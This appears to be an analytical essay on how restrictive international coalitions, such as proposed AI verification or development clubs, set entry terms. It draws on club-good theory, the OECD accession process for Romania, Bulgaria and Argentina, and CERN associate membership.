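# How Outsiders Join Restrictive Coalitions: Accession Criteria, Associate Status and Open Clubs for International AI Cooperation

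## Exclusive and contestable coalitions: what the terms mean and why coalitions start small

International organisations differ widely in whom they let in. The United Nations has admitted nearly every state, while the G7 is a group of seven rich democracies. NATO, the Western military alliance, falls in between. It accepts new members only if they meet its conditions and every existing ally agrees. The terms of entry matter most when an organisation has something outsiders want, such as a security guarantee or access to research. Researchers have proposed organisations of this kind for artificial intelligence. Verification coalitions would be groups of states that accept limits on AI and check one another's compliance. Development coalitions would pool their members' money, computing power and staff to build advanced AI together.

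A coalition can go wrong by admitting too many states or too few. One that admits everyone may lose its secrets, because each additional government could leak them, and its strictness, because lax members will press for lax rules. One that admits nobody new may lose legitimacy with the states that have to live with its decisions, and may drive them to build a rival. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal 2001) gives a practical reason for letting states in, since those left out might evade or undermine the rules. It also notes how long an early exclusion can last. Germany and Japan have never managed to reverse the decision of 1944–45 that kept them out of the permanent seats on the UN Security Council. Powerful states that dislike how one body handles an issue can move it to another. When the countries that generate most patents wanted stronger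 enforcement, they moved intellectual property from the World Intellectual Property Organization to the World Trade Organization (WTO).

### Club goods

Economists call what such a body holds a club good, meaning a benefit that members share and can keep from outsiders. James Buchanan brought the idea into economics in his 1965 article "An Economic Theory of Clubs". Earlier theory had dealt mainly with private goods such as bread, which only one household can eat, and pure public goods such as clean air, which everyone enjoys whether or not they pay. Buchanan studied the wide range of goods between these extremes, and his standard example was a swimming pool.

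Suppose a pool costs C a year and n households share the bill equally. Each pays C/n, and one more household saves each existing member roughly C/n². The saving shrinks quickly as the club grows, while the pool gets more crowded. Members do best to keep admitting households until the saving from one more no longer outweighs the extra crowding. A bigger pool relieves the crowding but costs more, so the best membership and the best pool size depend on each other. Essential Scholars' *Essential James Buchanan* (2023) explains that Buchanan solved for both at once. His wider aim, according to *Retrospectives*, an article on the history of the idea in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, was an account of shared services in which each person pays exactly what he wants to pay, with no outside authority adding up everyone's welfare. That suits states rather well, since no outside authority can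 force them to join a coalition and pay for it.

Crowding takes other forms among states. Thirty governments can use a secret as well as three can, but each additional holder raises the chance of a leak. Adding states to a common rule does not wear it out, but each one with a say over the rule may want it looser. On the other hand, more members spread the costs further and bring more of the world under the rule. The best size of a coalition therefore depends on what it shares, and need not be the same for a body that guards designs as for one that inspects data centres.

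Coalitions also differ in how easily members can exclude outsiders from the benefits. Koremenos and colleagues contrast alliance guarantees, which members can easily deny to non-members, with the benefits of cutting ozone-depleting gases, which reach the whole world. When members can't withhold the benefit itself, they can sometimes penalize outsiders for not joining, as in proposals for climate clubs that charge a tariff on imports from non-members.

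### Two properties and four tests

A coalition is exclusive if it can withhold a valued benefit, secret or power from non-members. It is contestable if its entry terms are public, meeting them secures entry, and outsiders can challenge both its refusals and its criteria. A coalition can be both. In most countries, for example, only licensed doctors may practise medicine, but anyone can read the licensing requirements, those who meet them get a licence, and rejected candidates can appeal.

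No treaty defines a contestable coalition, and research on international organisations has no settled term for one, so this is a working definition. It has four tests.

1. Are the criteria public? An outsider should be able to find out, before it applies, what the members will ask of it.
2. Does meeting the criteria secure entry? If members keep complete discretion after an applicant has done everything they asked, the criteria amount to advice.
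3. Must members give reasons for a refusal, and can someone review it? The reviewer might be a court, an independent panel or, more weakly, the same members at a fixed later date.
4. Can outsiders get the criteria changed? Founders write entry terms to suit themselves, and a state may have a good case that a condition is arbitrary or out of date.

Most bodies will pass some of these tests and fail others, or pass one in part. The WTO publishes its agreements, and Koremenos and colleagues point out that it requires applicants to bring their main economic rules into line with those agreements. But each applicant also negotiates its own terms of entry with the existing members, so it cannot learn all the conditions of joining from the agreements alone.

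The most common obstacle to secure entry is the consensus veto, which lets any one member block a decision, including an admission. An applicant may meet every published condition and still wait for years because of an unrelated quarrel with one member. This has happened in the Missile Technology Control Regime, a group of states that coordinate their controls on missile exports. Members understandably want this veto. Koremenos and colleagues observe that each state's control shrinks as a body grows, and that a state without a veto can protect itself unilaterally only by leaving. European Union members accepted this loss of control as the union expanded, and moved many decisions to weighted majority voting. Members of a body that handles weapons technology have more to fear from a bad admission, because they may be unable to undo it once the newcomer has seen the files.

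### When a restrictive membership makes sense

Koremenos and colleagues treat membership as one of several features that states choose deliberately when they design an institution, along with its voting rules and the range of issues it covers, among others. They offer conjectures about these choices, generalised from rational-choice theory. The article explains the conjectures but does not formally derive them, and each holds only if everything else stays the same.

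The first conjecture on membership is that states restrict entry more as the enforcement problem, meaning the temptation to cheat, gets worse. Large groups find it harder to stop members from benefiting from a common effort without contributing to it. A club eases the problem by reserving the benefit for those who contribute. Punishing a cheater can also hurt the members who comply. If three states cooperate and one keeps breaking the agreement, perhaps because it lacks the capacity to comply, the other two may have to suspend their own cooperation to punish it. They might have done better to leave that state out. Where nobody gains by cheating, as with most technical standards, these reasons for restricting entry don't apply and membership tends to be open.

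A second conjecture is that states set demanding entry conditions when they are uncertain about what other states really want.

The remaining conjecture, by contrast, is that disputes over how to divide the gains favour a wider membership. States sometimes care less about what they gain than about whether a competitor gains more, and between two rivals this can prevent a deal that would benefit both. With more members, the comparison matters somewhat less, and a state that does worse in a bargain with one partner can do better in a bargain with another.

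A coalition may well face both a strong temptation to cheat and a bitter dispute over shares. The theory then gives a reason to stay small and a reason to grow, but no way to weigh them. It is more useful as a list of questions about a proposed coalition than as a formula for its size.

### Admitting states in sequence

Founders can also change the terms of this choice by deciding who joins when. In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) observe that multilateral organisations grow over time and rarely start at full size. They argue that states may do well to admit others in order of how much cooperation each one wants, beginning with the keenest.

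*Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan 2004) gives a simplified version of their model. Eleven states are ranked from the one that wants the strictest limit on pollution to the one that wants the loosest, and a majority of members picks one limit for all members. If all eleven join at the start, the sixth state's preferred limit wins, because it is the median. If only the first five join, the third state's much stricter limit wins. This implies that a coalition should start with the most committed states and admit the others as they become more willing.

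A toy example with illustrative numbers shows how the order of entry matters under consensus. Founders A, B and C prefer a rule of strictness 10, 9 and 8, on a scale where 0 means no rule. An applicant, D, prefers 3. One rule binds every member, and each state loses a point for every step between the rule and its preferred level.

Suppose first that all four start the coalition together. Each gains from every step up from 0 to 3. D is content at 3 and blocks anything stricter, so the rule stays at 3.

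Now suppose A, B and C negotiate first, without D. They settle on a rule of 8, the strictest C will accept. When D applies, loosening the rule would take the consent of all three founders, and none of them wants a looser rule, so D must accept 8 or stay out. Every state has the same preferences as in the first case, but the veto now keeps the rule strict instead of loose, because 8 remains in force unless the founders agree to change it.

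D loses 5 points under a rule of 8, so it will join only if the club good is worth more than 5 points to it. If D can enjoy the same benefit from outside, it has no reason to join, so founding the coalition first draws in a reluctant latecomer only when the coalition is exclusive.

The founders may be better off even if D never joins. Three states at 8 produce more total restraint than four at 3, and the total matters most when harm accumulates, as it does with pollution. But a small, strict start is a poor strategy when the main threat comes from the least careful state and that state stays out. If one unregulated laboratory can release a dangerous pathogen, a rule of 3 that covers everybody may be safer than a rule of 8 that leaves D with no rule.

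How hard the rule is to change matters as much as the order of entry. Suppose the founders still begin at 8, but their charter lets a simple majority of members loosen the rule later. One latecomer makes no difference, since D would have only one vote out of four. But enough latecomers could loosen the rule, as the table shows for latecomers who all prefer 3.

| Latecomers admitted | Total members | Votes needed to loosen | Votes in favour | Resulting rule |
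|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 8 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 8 |
| 3 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 4 | 4 | 3 |

Once the fourth latecomer is admitted, a single vote lowers the rule from 8 to 3. A two-thirds requirement would delay this drop until the sixth latecomer joined and supplied the sixth of nine votes. Founders who do the arithmetic will foresee this and turn away the fourth applicant even if it fully complies with the rule, because good conduct would not remove their objection to its vote.

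A coalition whose rules are hard to loosen can safely promise entry to anyone who meets them, while a coalition whose rules a majority can loosen has reason to keep its discretion over admissions. Requiring consensus to change the rules makes secure entry safe for the founders, but the coalition then does worse on the fourth test, because an outsider with a good argument will find it hard to get a criterion changed. A charter could reduce this problem by setting a high threshold for weakening the substantive rule and a lower one for correcting an unrelated entry condition. Requiring consensus also has a drawback for the founders, because D gains a veto once it joins and can block any later attempt to tighten the rule beyond 8.

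### When breadth does not cost depth

All of this assumes that the same rules apply to every member. Gilligan objects that many agreements set different rules for different members, and that the trade-off between broad membership and deep cooperation then disappears for a large class of problems. For example, the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, set different emission limits for different states.

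In his own model, one state proposes a treaty that names the states it invites and sets a limit for each. If any invited state refuses, bargaining starts again with a newly drawn proposer. Once a treaty is in force, members punish a cheater by temporarily returning to their old policies. The proposer therefore offers each invited state just enough to make it sign and then comply.

Gilligan models a case with five states. Without a treaty, four of them would pollute at a level of 1 and the fifth at a level of 2. A treaty among all five brings the fifth down to 1.34, the proposer to about 0.51 and the other three to 0.11 each, for a total of about 2.18. If the first four could commit to leaving the fifth out, it would stay at 2, the three non-proposers would cut only to 0.33, and total pollution would be about 3.47. Including the reluctant state deepens the others' commitments because they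 value its reduction, though modest, enough to cut more of their own pollution in return.

The result depends on a strong assumption that, in the model, a single refusal means no treaty for anyone in that round. The fifth state would prefer to stay outside and benefit from the others' cuts while making none, but it signs because refusing would block the treaty. Gilligan acknowledges this as a limitation, since real treaties usually enter into force without every relevant state.

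He also has some historical support. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60 per cent of the market economies of the time, including some of the most protectionist countries in the world. Nobody kept India out for fear that it would dilute the agreement. But *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?*, a study of the GATT and WTO, points out that a body can start broad without harm and still suffer from growth later. Both did most for trade when they had the fewest members, and the effect faded as more joined. That fits the worry about consensus in a growing body, though later entrants also differed from the founders in wealth and trade, so it is hard to attribute the decline to numbers alone.

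Other work suggests that the trade-off depends on the stage of cooperation and on what one means by depth. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that it is present when a large group of states negotiates its first agreement, because their preferences differ so much, and expect it to be absent from follow-up agreements. The toy example is similar, in that the hard bargaining ends at the founding and latecomers face a settled rule. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, think the dilemma as usually stated is probably misleading, because depth has several components. An agreement can contain very precise obligations but hardly any means of checking them, and a state that objects to one component may accept the other.

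Gilligan's case for admitting more members is strong when a coalition's rules can differ between members and weak when they can't. Limits on how much of something each state may own or emit can often differ, but rules for protecting a shared secret mostly have to be the same for everyone, since a thief can steal it from any one careless member.

### Entry conditions as a screen

Founders seldom know which number an applicant really prefers, and a state that prefers 3 has reason to claim that it prefers 8 if that would get it admitted. This uncertainty underlies the conjecture about demanding entry conditions. Koremenos and colleagues argue that membership can work as a costly signal, and that a good condition is one that a committed state will accept and an uncommitted state will not. When joining is easy, the other members learn almost nothing about a state from its decision to join.

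An entry condition screens applicants only if it hurts uncommitted states more than committed ones. In the earlier example, suppose membership is worth 4 points to any applicant. A state that prefers 7 gives up 1 point by accepting the rule of 8, so it joins, while D would give up 5 and stays out. The founders therefore learn something from who applies, without having to take anyone's word. An entrance fee in place of the rule would not separate the two states, because both value membership equally. A fee of 3 would let both in, and a fee of 5 would deter both. This is why reforms and inspections make better entry conditions than payments do.

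*Trust Building, Trust Breaking* (Kydd 2001) applies this reasoning to NATO's admission of Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic. NATO required candidates to meet domestic political conditions and to bring their armed forces up to agreed levels. Only states committed to cooperation would accept such terms. In Kydd's account, enlargement built trust with the new members but damaged it with Russia.

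Supporters and critics of NATO enlargement still disagree about how much damage it did and whether the gains were worth it. Goldgeier and Itzkowitz Shifrinson (2020) review the debate in *Evaluating NATO Enlargement*. Supporters expected enlargement to stabilise Europe east of Germany and help spread democracy, while critics warned that it would antagonise Russia and oblige the allies to defend states of doubtful strategic value. The review found that the debate had changed little after several rounds of enlargement. The case complicates the idea that only closed coalitions provoke rivals. A state that sees no realistic prospect of joining may take each new admission as a threat, even if the procedure was fair to the new member.

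Screening at entry also cannot ensure later compliance. It shows what a government will concede to join, but a later government may regret the bargain once the coalition has no further reward to offer. Members that rely on strict entry criteria will still need a way to check compliance after accession and to suspend a state that backslides.

This kind of screen also needs a credible promise of admission. If an applicant must spend c on reforms before the members vote, and membership is worth b, the reforms are worthwhile only if the chance of admission multiplied by b exceeds c. A veto that any member can cast for unrelated reasons lowers that chance for sincere and insincere applicants alike. Some sincere applicants will then decide against the reforms, and the members will lose the applicants that the conditions were meant to identify.

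## OECD accession: entry after review by committees

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) is a body of 38 countries, most of them rich market democracies. Its members compare their policies, review one another's performance and agree on standards for subjects from bribery to chemical safety. A candidate has to convince more than twenty committees that its laws and policies meet those standards, and then every existing member has to agree to admit it. Few international bodies examine newcomers so closely, so the OECD is a good test of how far written criteria can bind members who can still veto a candidate.

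The OECD has less to withhold than a military alliance. It publishes much of its research, and non-members can sign up to many of its standards, including its Recommendation on AI. Only members can vote on new standards and gain the reputation that comes with a seat. That reputation may be worth money. Luca Niculescu, who negotiated Romania's accession before he became prime minister in autumn 2026, argues that joining would give Romania access to large investment funds that restrict which countries they invest in, according to Antena 3's *România este foarte aproape de aderarea la OCDE, anunță premierul Luca Niculescu*. He expects membership to add 0.8 to 1 per cent to GDP each year. This is a politician's estimate of the benefits of his own project, and it would be hard to test because candidates reform their economies while they apply.

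### Getting talks opened

A country can ask to join, or the OECD's Council, where all the members sit, can take the initiative. According to an OECD summary of the procedure, the Secretary-General, who heads the organisation's staff, then gives the Council information about the country under a 2017 framework. The Council may then, at its discretion, open talks or offer a looser form of cooperation instead.

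The framework has four criteria: like-mindedness, significant player, mutual benefit and global considerations. The roadmap that the OECD (2024) adopted for Argentina ties like-mindedness to democracy, the rule of law, human rights and open markets, and to how a country behaves in discussions, such as whether it seeks consensus and accepts peer review. The other three criteria mean roughly what their names suggest, and the roadmap sets no threshold for any of them. On 25 January 2022 the Council applied all four to Brazil and Croatia, among others, and opened talks with both, though Brazil has more than fifty times Croatia's population.

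An applicant may wait longer for talks to open than at any other stage. Romania applied in April 2004 and waited almost eighteen years, according to Calea Europeană's *Oana Țoiu*, a report on a statement by Romania's foreign minister. Bulgaria first asked to join in 2007, according to Novinite's *Bulgaria Eyes OECD Membership by 2027, but Challenges Remain*, and the Council opened talks with both countries on the same day. The European Union had examined both countries' laws and admitted them in 2007. EU and OECD standards differ, but it is hard to believe that the two countries were unfit even to start OECD talks for the next fifteen years.

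### The committee reviews

Members that open accession talks commit only to examining the candidate. The Council then adopts a roadmap, which names the committees and what each will look for. The five countries that started alongside Argentina had their roadmaps by June 2022, but Argentina did not get its own until March 2024. The Council had asked each candidate to confirm that it shared the members' stated values and priorities, and had told the Secretary-General to draft roadmaps as positive replies came in. A candidate can therefore delay its own case by replying late.

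Argentina's first task under the OECD roadmap is to write an Initial Memorandum, a self-assessment against every OECD legal instrument that applies to all members, including those Argentina already follows. Where its law falls short, Argentina proposes changes and a schedule for making them. It can ask for an exemption from part of an instrument only if existing members' practice allows one.

Each of 26 committees then receives the part of the memorandum that concerns it. The OECD's permanent staff, the Secretariat, gather more information and write a background report, which the OECD may publish. For the report on Romanian agriculture, for example, they sent Romania a questionnaire and followed up on its answers. The committee discusses the report with the candidate, sometimes over several rounds, and also meets without the candidate. It must judge whether the candidate is willing and able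 to apply the OECD's legal instruments in the committee's field, and how the candidate's policies compare with what the OECD considers best practice.

An appendix to the roadmap lists principles for these judgements, some much more precise than others. The principles on bribery require Argentina to make it a crime to bribe foreign officials, hold companies liable for doing so, and stop firms from claiming bribes as tax deductions. A lawyer could check most of this by reading Argentina's statutes. But the Committee on Financial Markets looks for a financial system that is "sufficiently open, efficient and sound", and must decide for itself what is sufficient.

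Each committee lists the reforms that the candidate must adopt before the review can end. Its chair may write to the candidate to explain the problems it has found and the next steps. Once satisfied, the committee adopts a formal opinion, and the Council receives all the opinions as one package. A single opinion may require many smaller examinations. Romania needed positive assessments from ten subsidiary groups before the Committee on Fiscal Affairs would adopt its opinion, according to Știri pe Surse's *Adoption of Formal Opinion in OECD Committee on Fiscal Affairs*.

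During the review, Argentina may attend meetings of every committee open to all members. It can join the discussions and read the documents, except in confidential sessions, but it takes no part in decisions. A candidate that already has a stronger standing in a committee keeps it. In December 2025, Romania became the first Associate of the Development Assistance Committee, where donor countries coordinate their aid (OECD, 2025). An Associate shares in that committee's decisions, except those about which OECD members may join it, so Romania gained a say over aid standards before it had one over OECD policy in general.

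The candidate pays for the staff time, missions and meetings that its examination requires. Argentina owes these costs from the date the Council decided to open talks, before the roadmap existed. It pays an estimated amount in advance each year, and the two sides settle the difference at the end. These fees are probably small compared with the cost of the reforms.

### Invitation, entry and reporting

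After the last review, Argentina submits a Final Statement accepting the obligations of membership, with any agreed exemptions. The Secretary-General passes this to the Council with the committees' opinions and a recommendation. The Council then decides, by unanimity, whether to invite Argentina and on what terms. If Argentina is invited, it and the OECD sign a public Accession Agreement. Argentina becomes a member once it has ratified the agreement and deposited its accession document with the French government. Until then, it can take part in the Council's work without a vote.

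Under the roadmap, before joining, candidates must adopt the reforms that committees consider essential, but a committee can also ask for further action after entry and set dates for progress reports. In its Final Statement, Argentina has to agree to send these reports, pay for their evaluation and let the Secretariat publish an annual summary. According to the OECD's *Accession to the Organisation*, Colombia, Costa Rica, Latvia and Lithuania accepted similar terms. The OECD closed Latvia's reporting in 2018, two years after it joined, whereas Colombia, a member since 2020, still had a summary for 2023. The reports let members notice backsliding, but the roadmap contains no penalty for it, so the pressure on a new member comes mostly from embarrassment.

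### Rules in the middle, discretion at both ends

The committee stage comes closest to testing candidates against criteria published in advance. The legal instruments are online and the principles are in the roadmap, so a candidate can see most of what it has to change before it starts. But the lists of principles are explicitly incomplete, and committees may consider other matters within their field. They may also consider a candidate's position on rules that OECD members generally follow, such as major multilateral agreements.

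Members have discretion before and after the reviews. They decide whether to open talks, and at the end they may weigh "any other relevant information" alongside the committees' opinions, including doubts about the candidate's values. They can vote no even after twenty-six favourable opinions. The roadmap states that bilateral issues should not be an impediment, an unusual provision for a club where each member has a veto. But a member that blocks a candidate over a border dispute faces no sanction under the roadmap, and could describe its objection as a concern about like-mindedness.

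The Council may also change the roadmap partway through if circumstances change. This keeps newcomers from entering under old standards, since the OECD keeps adopting new ones, but it also gives members some power over a candidate that has already made most of its reforms. Suppose a candidate values membership at 10 points and the reforms impose a burden of 6. After completing them, it faces a new demand with a burden of 5. It can't recover the 6, so it weighs 5 against 10 and agrees, although it would never have started if it had known that the total would be 11. A candidate that foresees this will stay away unless it trusts the members to leave the terms alone. Reforms that the government wanted anyway reduce the risk, since they are worth having even if the application fails.

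On past evidence, candidates have had good reason to trust the members once talks begin. The Council opened talks with nine countries between 2007 and 2015, and eight of them are now members.

| Candidate | Talks opened | Outcome | Time from opening to outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chile, Estonia, Israel, Slovenia | 2007 | Joined in 2010 | About 3 years |
| Russia | 2007 | OECD ended the process in February 2022 | About 15 years |
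| Latvia | May 2013 | Joined in July 2016 | 3 years 1 month |
| Colombia | May 2013 | Joined in April 2020 | 6 years 11 months |
| Lithuania | April 2015 | Joined in July 2018 | 3 years 3 months |
| Costa Rica | April 2015 | Joined in May 2021 | 6 years 1 month |

A success rate of eight in nine makes it reasonable for a country to undertake difficult reforms in the hope of joining. But the rate probably understates the effect of the veto, because members choose carefully which countries can begin talks. A country that some member would never accept probably never begins them, so it isn't counted as a refusal. The sample is also small, and no country that began talks after 2015 had become a member by the autumn of 2026.

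### Where the current candidates stand

The OECD had eight accession candidates in October 2026, according to AGERPRES's *PM-designate Niculescu on Romania's accession to OECD* (2026). Six, including Romania, Bulgaria and Argentina, had been candidates since January 2022. Indonesia followed in February 2024 and Thailand in June 2024.

Romania has gone furthest. It had to satisfy 25 committees, one fewer than Argentina, and it collected seven opinions in about three months at the start of 2026. The Investment Committee adopted the 24th on 2 April, according to Romania Insider's *Romania receives 24th favorable opinion out of 25 needed to join OECD*. The process then stalled, and in mid-November Niculescu was still reporting 24 opinions out of 25. At the end of that month, a Romanian ministry said that the OECD's Secretary-General, Mathias Cormann, saw prospects of Romania finishing by the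 end of 2026, according to Știrile ProTV's *Cel mai important proiect al României după aderarea la NATO și UE* (2026). He had earlier thought an invitation possible in June. If the invitation came in December, Romania would still have to ratify the agreement, so full membership would probably come later.

By then Romania had been in talks for four years and ten months. Latvia and Lithuania needed less time and Colombia and Costa Rica needed more, so Romania's pace is not unusual.

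Bulgaria started on the same day and also faces 25 reviews, but it has moved more slowly. BNT's *Outgoing PM Zhelyazkov* reports that it had completed seven by early 2025 and another nine by February 2026, and that it expected to complete two more very soon, which would leave seven. Bulgaria had once expected to join in 2025. When students in Sofia asked Cormann for a date, he said there was no single magic button, only many buttons that Bulgaria had to press, according to BNT's *OECD Secretary-General Mathias Cormann Speaks to Students at Sofia University*. Accession requires unanimity, so Bulgaria needs the support of all 38 members. It was still a candidate in September 2026, when Slovakia's prime minister promised to support its bid, according to Cyprus News Agency's *Η Σλοβακία στηρίζει πλήρως την ένταξη της Βουλγαρίας στον ΟΟΣΑ* (2026).

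According to Niculescu, Argentina, Indonesia and Thailand were all behind Romania in October 2026. By the end of November, Argentina had been in the process as long as Romania, Indonesia had been in talks for two years and nine months, and Thailand for about two years and five months. Even the fastest recent candidates needed around three years. Argentina waited more than two years for its roadmap, while Indonesia waited only 38 days. The OECD (2024) roadmap for Indonesia lists the same 26 committees as Argentina's, so two very different economies face much the same examination.

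### Whether politics decides who gets in

Christina Davis, a political scientist at Harvard, argues in *Discriminatory Clubs* (2023) that states use loose entry rules to let in their friends. She collected data on the membership rules of more than three hundred international organisations and examined how closely membership follows geopolitical ties such as military alliances. In her account, these ties can matter more than an applicant's merits or policies. A criterion like like-mindedness would allow this, because members can apply it to a country's foreign policy as easily as to its competition law. Under the roadmap, they may openly consider how a candidate behaves in other international forums.

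It is hard to tell whether the OECD admits countries for their political alignment or for their policies. Most members are market democracies, and many market democracies are allies of the United States, so alliances would predict membership quite well even if the committees never considered them. Controlling for income and democracy reduces this problem but does not remove it, because nobody can measure how well a country that never became a candidate would have done in review by 26 committees. The current candidates also include countries that are not close Western allies. Brazil belongs to BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes Russia and China, and Indonesia joined BRICS in 2025, less than a year after its OECD talks began. Alignment is evidently not a strict condition for starting talks, although neither country has yet faced the final vote.

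The OECD ended Russia's accession process after a Council meeting on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The timing makes clear that members were responding to the war, regardless of what the committees thought of Russian law. Most people would consider this a proper use of discretion, but it shows that members do stop accessions for reasons outside the technical reviews.

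Romania's missing opinion, from the Trade Committee, may be another example, though the evidence is weaker. Calea Europeană's *Victor Negrescu, întâlnire la Paris cu secretarul general OCDE* reports that in May 2026 Negrescu, a Romanian vice-president of the European Parliament, claimed that Romania had met practically every requirement and that the trade chapter would close once the EU and the United States approved their trade deal. The EU makes trade deals on behalf of all its members, so Romania could not have settled that through its own reforms. In September Romania's president said the country had met all 25 groups of technical conditions and was awaiting the political decision, according to Calea Europeană's *Nicușor Dan* (2026). Two months later the Trade Committee had still not given its opinion, the last one outstanding.

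If Negrescu is right, an outside dispute held up a review that is supposed to depend on Romania's own policies. But he was also claiming some credit for resolving the matter. Niculescu, who knew the case better, mentioned only a "small detail" in October that would be somewhat easier to settle once Romania had a fully empowered government, which suggests that at least some of the remaining work was domestic. Accession discussions are confidential, so outsiders can't tell which account is closer to the truth. That uncertainty might worry a candidate with a less influential ally among the members more than it worries Romania.

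### Evidence that candidates change their laws

Romania and Bulgaria have rewritten many laws during accession, which they would have little reason to do if alignment alone decided the outcome. Bulgaria's parliament passed eleven bills to carry out OECD recommendations in about eighteen months, the latest in January 2026, according to BNT's *Bulgaria Aims to Complete OECD Accession Process in 2026, Says Parliament Speaker* (2026). In May 2025 it set up a subcommittee for this work, with members from every party in parliament. Romania's parliament has a special committee for OECD bills, and Niculescu credits the accession process with more than a hundred reforms. According to Mediafax's *Cel mai mare proiect coordonat de Luca Niculescu* (2026), dozens of Romanian institutions had to change their laws, procedures or ways of working.

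Niculescu's count of a hundred reforms calls for some caution. Udrescu (2026), in *OCDE, ultimul aviz și premierul care își abandonează negocierile*, asks how many were laws passed by parliament, how many were government ordinances, how many were administrative, and what they cost. These are fair questions, since a revised form and a new bribery statute may each count as one reform. Some of these reforms would also have happened without the OECD, because Romania and Bulgaria are EU members with other reasons to change their laws, and Bulgaria was preparing to adopt the euro at the same time.

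The Bulgarian bills are better evidence because parliament passed them specifically to carry out OECD recommendations. They show that the prospect of membership can lead a legislature to pass reforms, at least when all its parties want to join. A count of bills can't show whether officials enforce them, and the progress reports after entry would be the best evidence of that.

This evidence is compatible with Davis. Politics may largely decide which countries get to start and whether the final vote succeeds, while the committees decide what a country must do in between. Even a friendly country still has to change its bribery law. The two kinds of evidence would conflict only if members regularly let allies skip the reviews. Romania, a NATO ally of most OECD members, still lacked an opinion from the Trade Committee after almost five years.

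### The OECD against the four tests

The OECD does well on making its criteria public. A government thinking of applying can read the roadmaps of earlier candidates, the legal instruments and the principles for each committee. But it can't fully predict which reforms the committees will ask for, because each committee draws up its list during the review. The criteria for opening talks are also public, but they are too vague for a country to tell whether it qualifies.

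Meeting the criteria does not guarantee entry. The Council must open talks before a country can begin the reviews, and must agree unanimously to admit it after it passes them. Eight of nine earlier candidates got in, so a candidate has more reason to expect entry than the rules alone give it. But that expectation rests on members' past practice, which a candidate cannot compel them to follow.

The committees give candidates useful explanations. A letter from a committee's chair sets out the problems and the recommended changes, and the candidate can respond with reforms and try again. The Council may also invite the candidate to discuss concerns about values. But the roadmap provides no appeal against a final refusal and does not require the Council to explain one. Even when the findings are favourable, published background reports must leave out the final evaluation. Outsiders therefore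 can't compare how strictly the committees treated two candidates, as anyone alleging discrimination would need to do.

The procedure would be fairer if members made more of their political choices before the reviews began. A country rejected at that stage has lost some time and pride, but one rejected after the reviews may have spent five years changing its laws and will have trouble persuading its parliament to try again. Members could promise to invite any candidate that receives a favourable opinion from every committee, unless it commits one of a few listed acts, such as invading a neighbour. This rule would still have let the OECD stop Russia's accession in 2022. However, all 38 members would have to agree to give up their power to reject a candidate for reasons they prefer not to state.

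Candidates have least influence over the criteria. Argentina can join a committee's discussion of a new standard and may persuade the members, but it has no vote and must then show that it complies. It also has no right to demand changes to its roadmap, which the Council can alter. Romania's seat in the Development Assistance Committee is a modest exception, because it lets a country outside the OECD help decide the rules in one field. The OECD could give other candidates the same standing in committees that have already approved them. For instance, a country that has met the chemicals committee's standards could vote on new ones while it waits for the Trade Committee's approval.

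## CERN associate membership: partial rights for a partial payment

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, runs the world's largest particle physics laboratory. Twelve European states founded it in the 1950s, and since 2010 it has taken applications from any part of the world. An OECD candidate can sit in committees while it applies, but the process is meant to end in full membership. CERN also offers associate membership as a lasting status, in which a state pays a fraction of the full dues and gets limited access to jobs and contracts but no vote.

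In September 2026 CERN had 25 members and 11 associates, according to CERN's *Our Member States*. The associates were Brazil, Chile, Croatia, Cyprus, India, Ireland, Latvia, Lithuania, Pakistan, Türkiye and Ukraine.

### Four kinds of standing

Members govern CERN through its Council, where only they can vote. Below them are two kinds of associate. Regular associates hold that status indefinitely. Associates in the pre-stage to membership serve a trial period for full membership, normally two to five years. Observers rank below associates. CERN has usually given observer status to states that made large contributions to its machines. Japan and the United States hold it for the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's main accelerator.

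A member's dues depend on its national income, and an associate pays a percentage of what it would owe as a member. *CERN's Enlargement Policy* (Tsesmelis, 2017), written by the then head of CERN's relations with associates and non-members, sets out most of the terms below. The Council revised parts of the policy in 2019, but Ireland's government was still quoting the same percentages in 2022.

| | Member | Associate in the pre-stage | Regular associate | Observer |
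|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Full dues, plus a one-off joining payment | At least 25% of full dues at first, rising towards 100%; at least CHF 1 million | At least 10% of full dues; at least CHF 1 million | No set dues; usually a contribution to a machine |
| Meetings | All Council sessions | Council except closed sessions; finance and science committees; European strategy sessions | Council except closed sessions; finance and science committees | Open Council sessions |
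| Vote | Yes | No | No | No |
| Jobs | All staff posts | Fixed-term posts and fellowships; a limited number of permanent posts in exceptional cases | Fixed-term posts and fellowships | No entitlement |
| Contracts | Firms may bid, with no ceiling | Firms may bid, up to a ceiling | Firms may bid, up to a ceiling | Firms normally can't bid |

The Council admitted Ireland, Cyprus and Estonia in closed sessions, so associates can neither vote on new entrants nor listen to the discussion.

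### How Ireland became an associate

CERN judges applicants for membership on five criteria: a solid base in particle physics, sufficiently developed industry, a government willing to support basic research, a long-term commitment to the field, and a benefit to both sides. None has a numerical threshold, so the Council appoints a task force to gather facts and report on whether the state qualifies. None resembles the OECD's criterion of like-mindedness. Pakistan became an associate member in 2015 and India in 2017, although the two are nuclear-armed rivals.

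Applicants for associate status go through a similar examination. CERN received Ireland's application on 25 November 2023, and the Council appointed a task force the next month. A year later the task force reported that Ireland met the criteria for associates, according to the CERN Council's *Council Resolution on the Admission of Ireland as an Associate Member State* (2025). On 12 December 2024 the Council authorised CERN's Director-General to send Ireland a draft agreement. In 2019 the Council had approved standard terms for all associates, so it mainly remained to settle how much Ireland would pay. Ireland accepted on 7 March 2025, and the Council admitted it on 28 March.

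Ireland signed the agreement on 8 May 2025 (CERN, 2025), and its parliament approved it in June. Ireland became an associate member on 22 October, 23 months after it applied (Department of Further and Higher Education, Research, Innovation and Science, *Ireland Joins CERN as an Associate Member State*, 2025).

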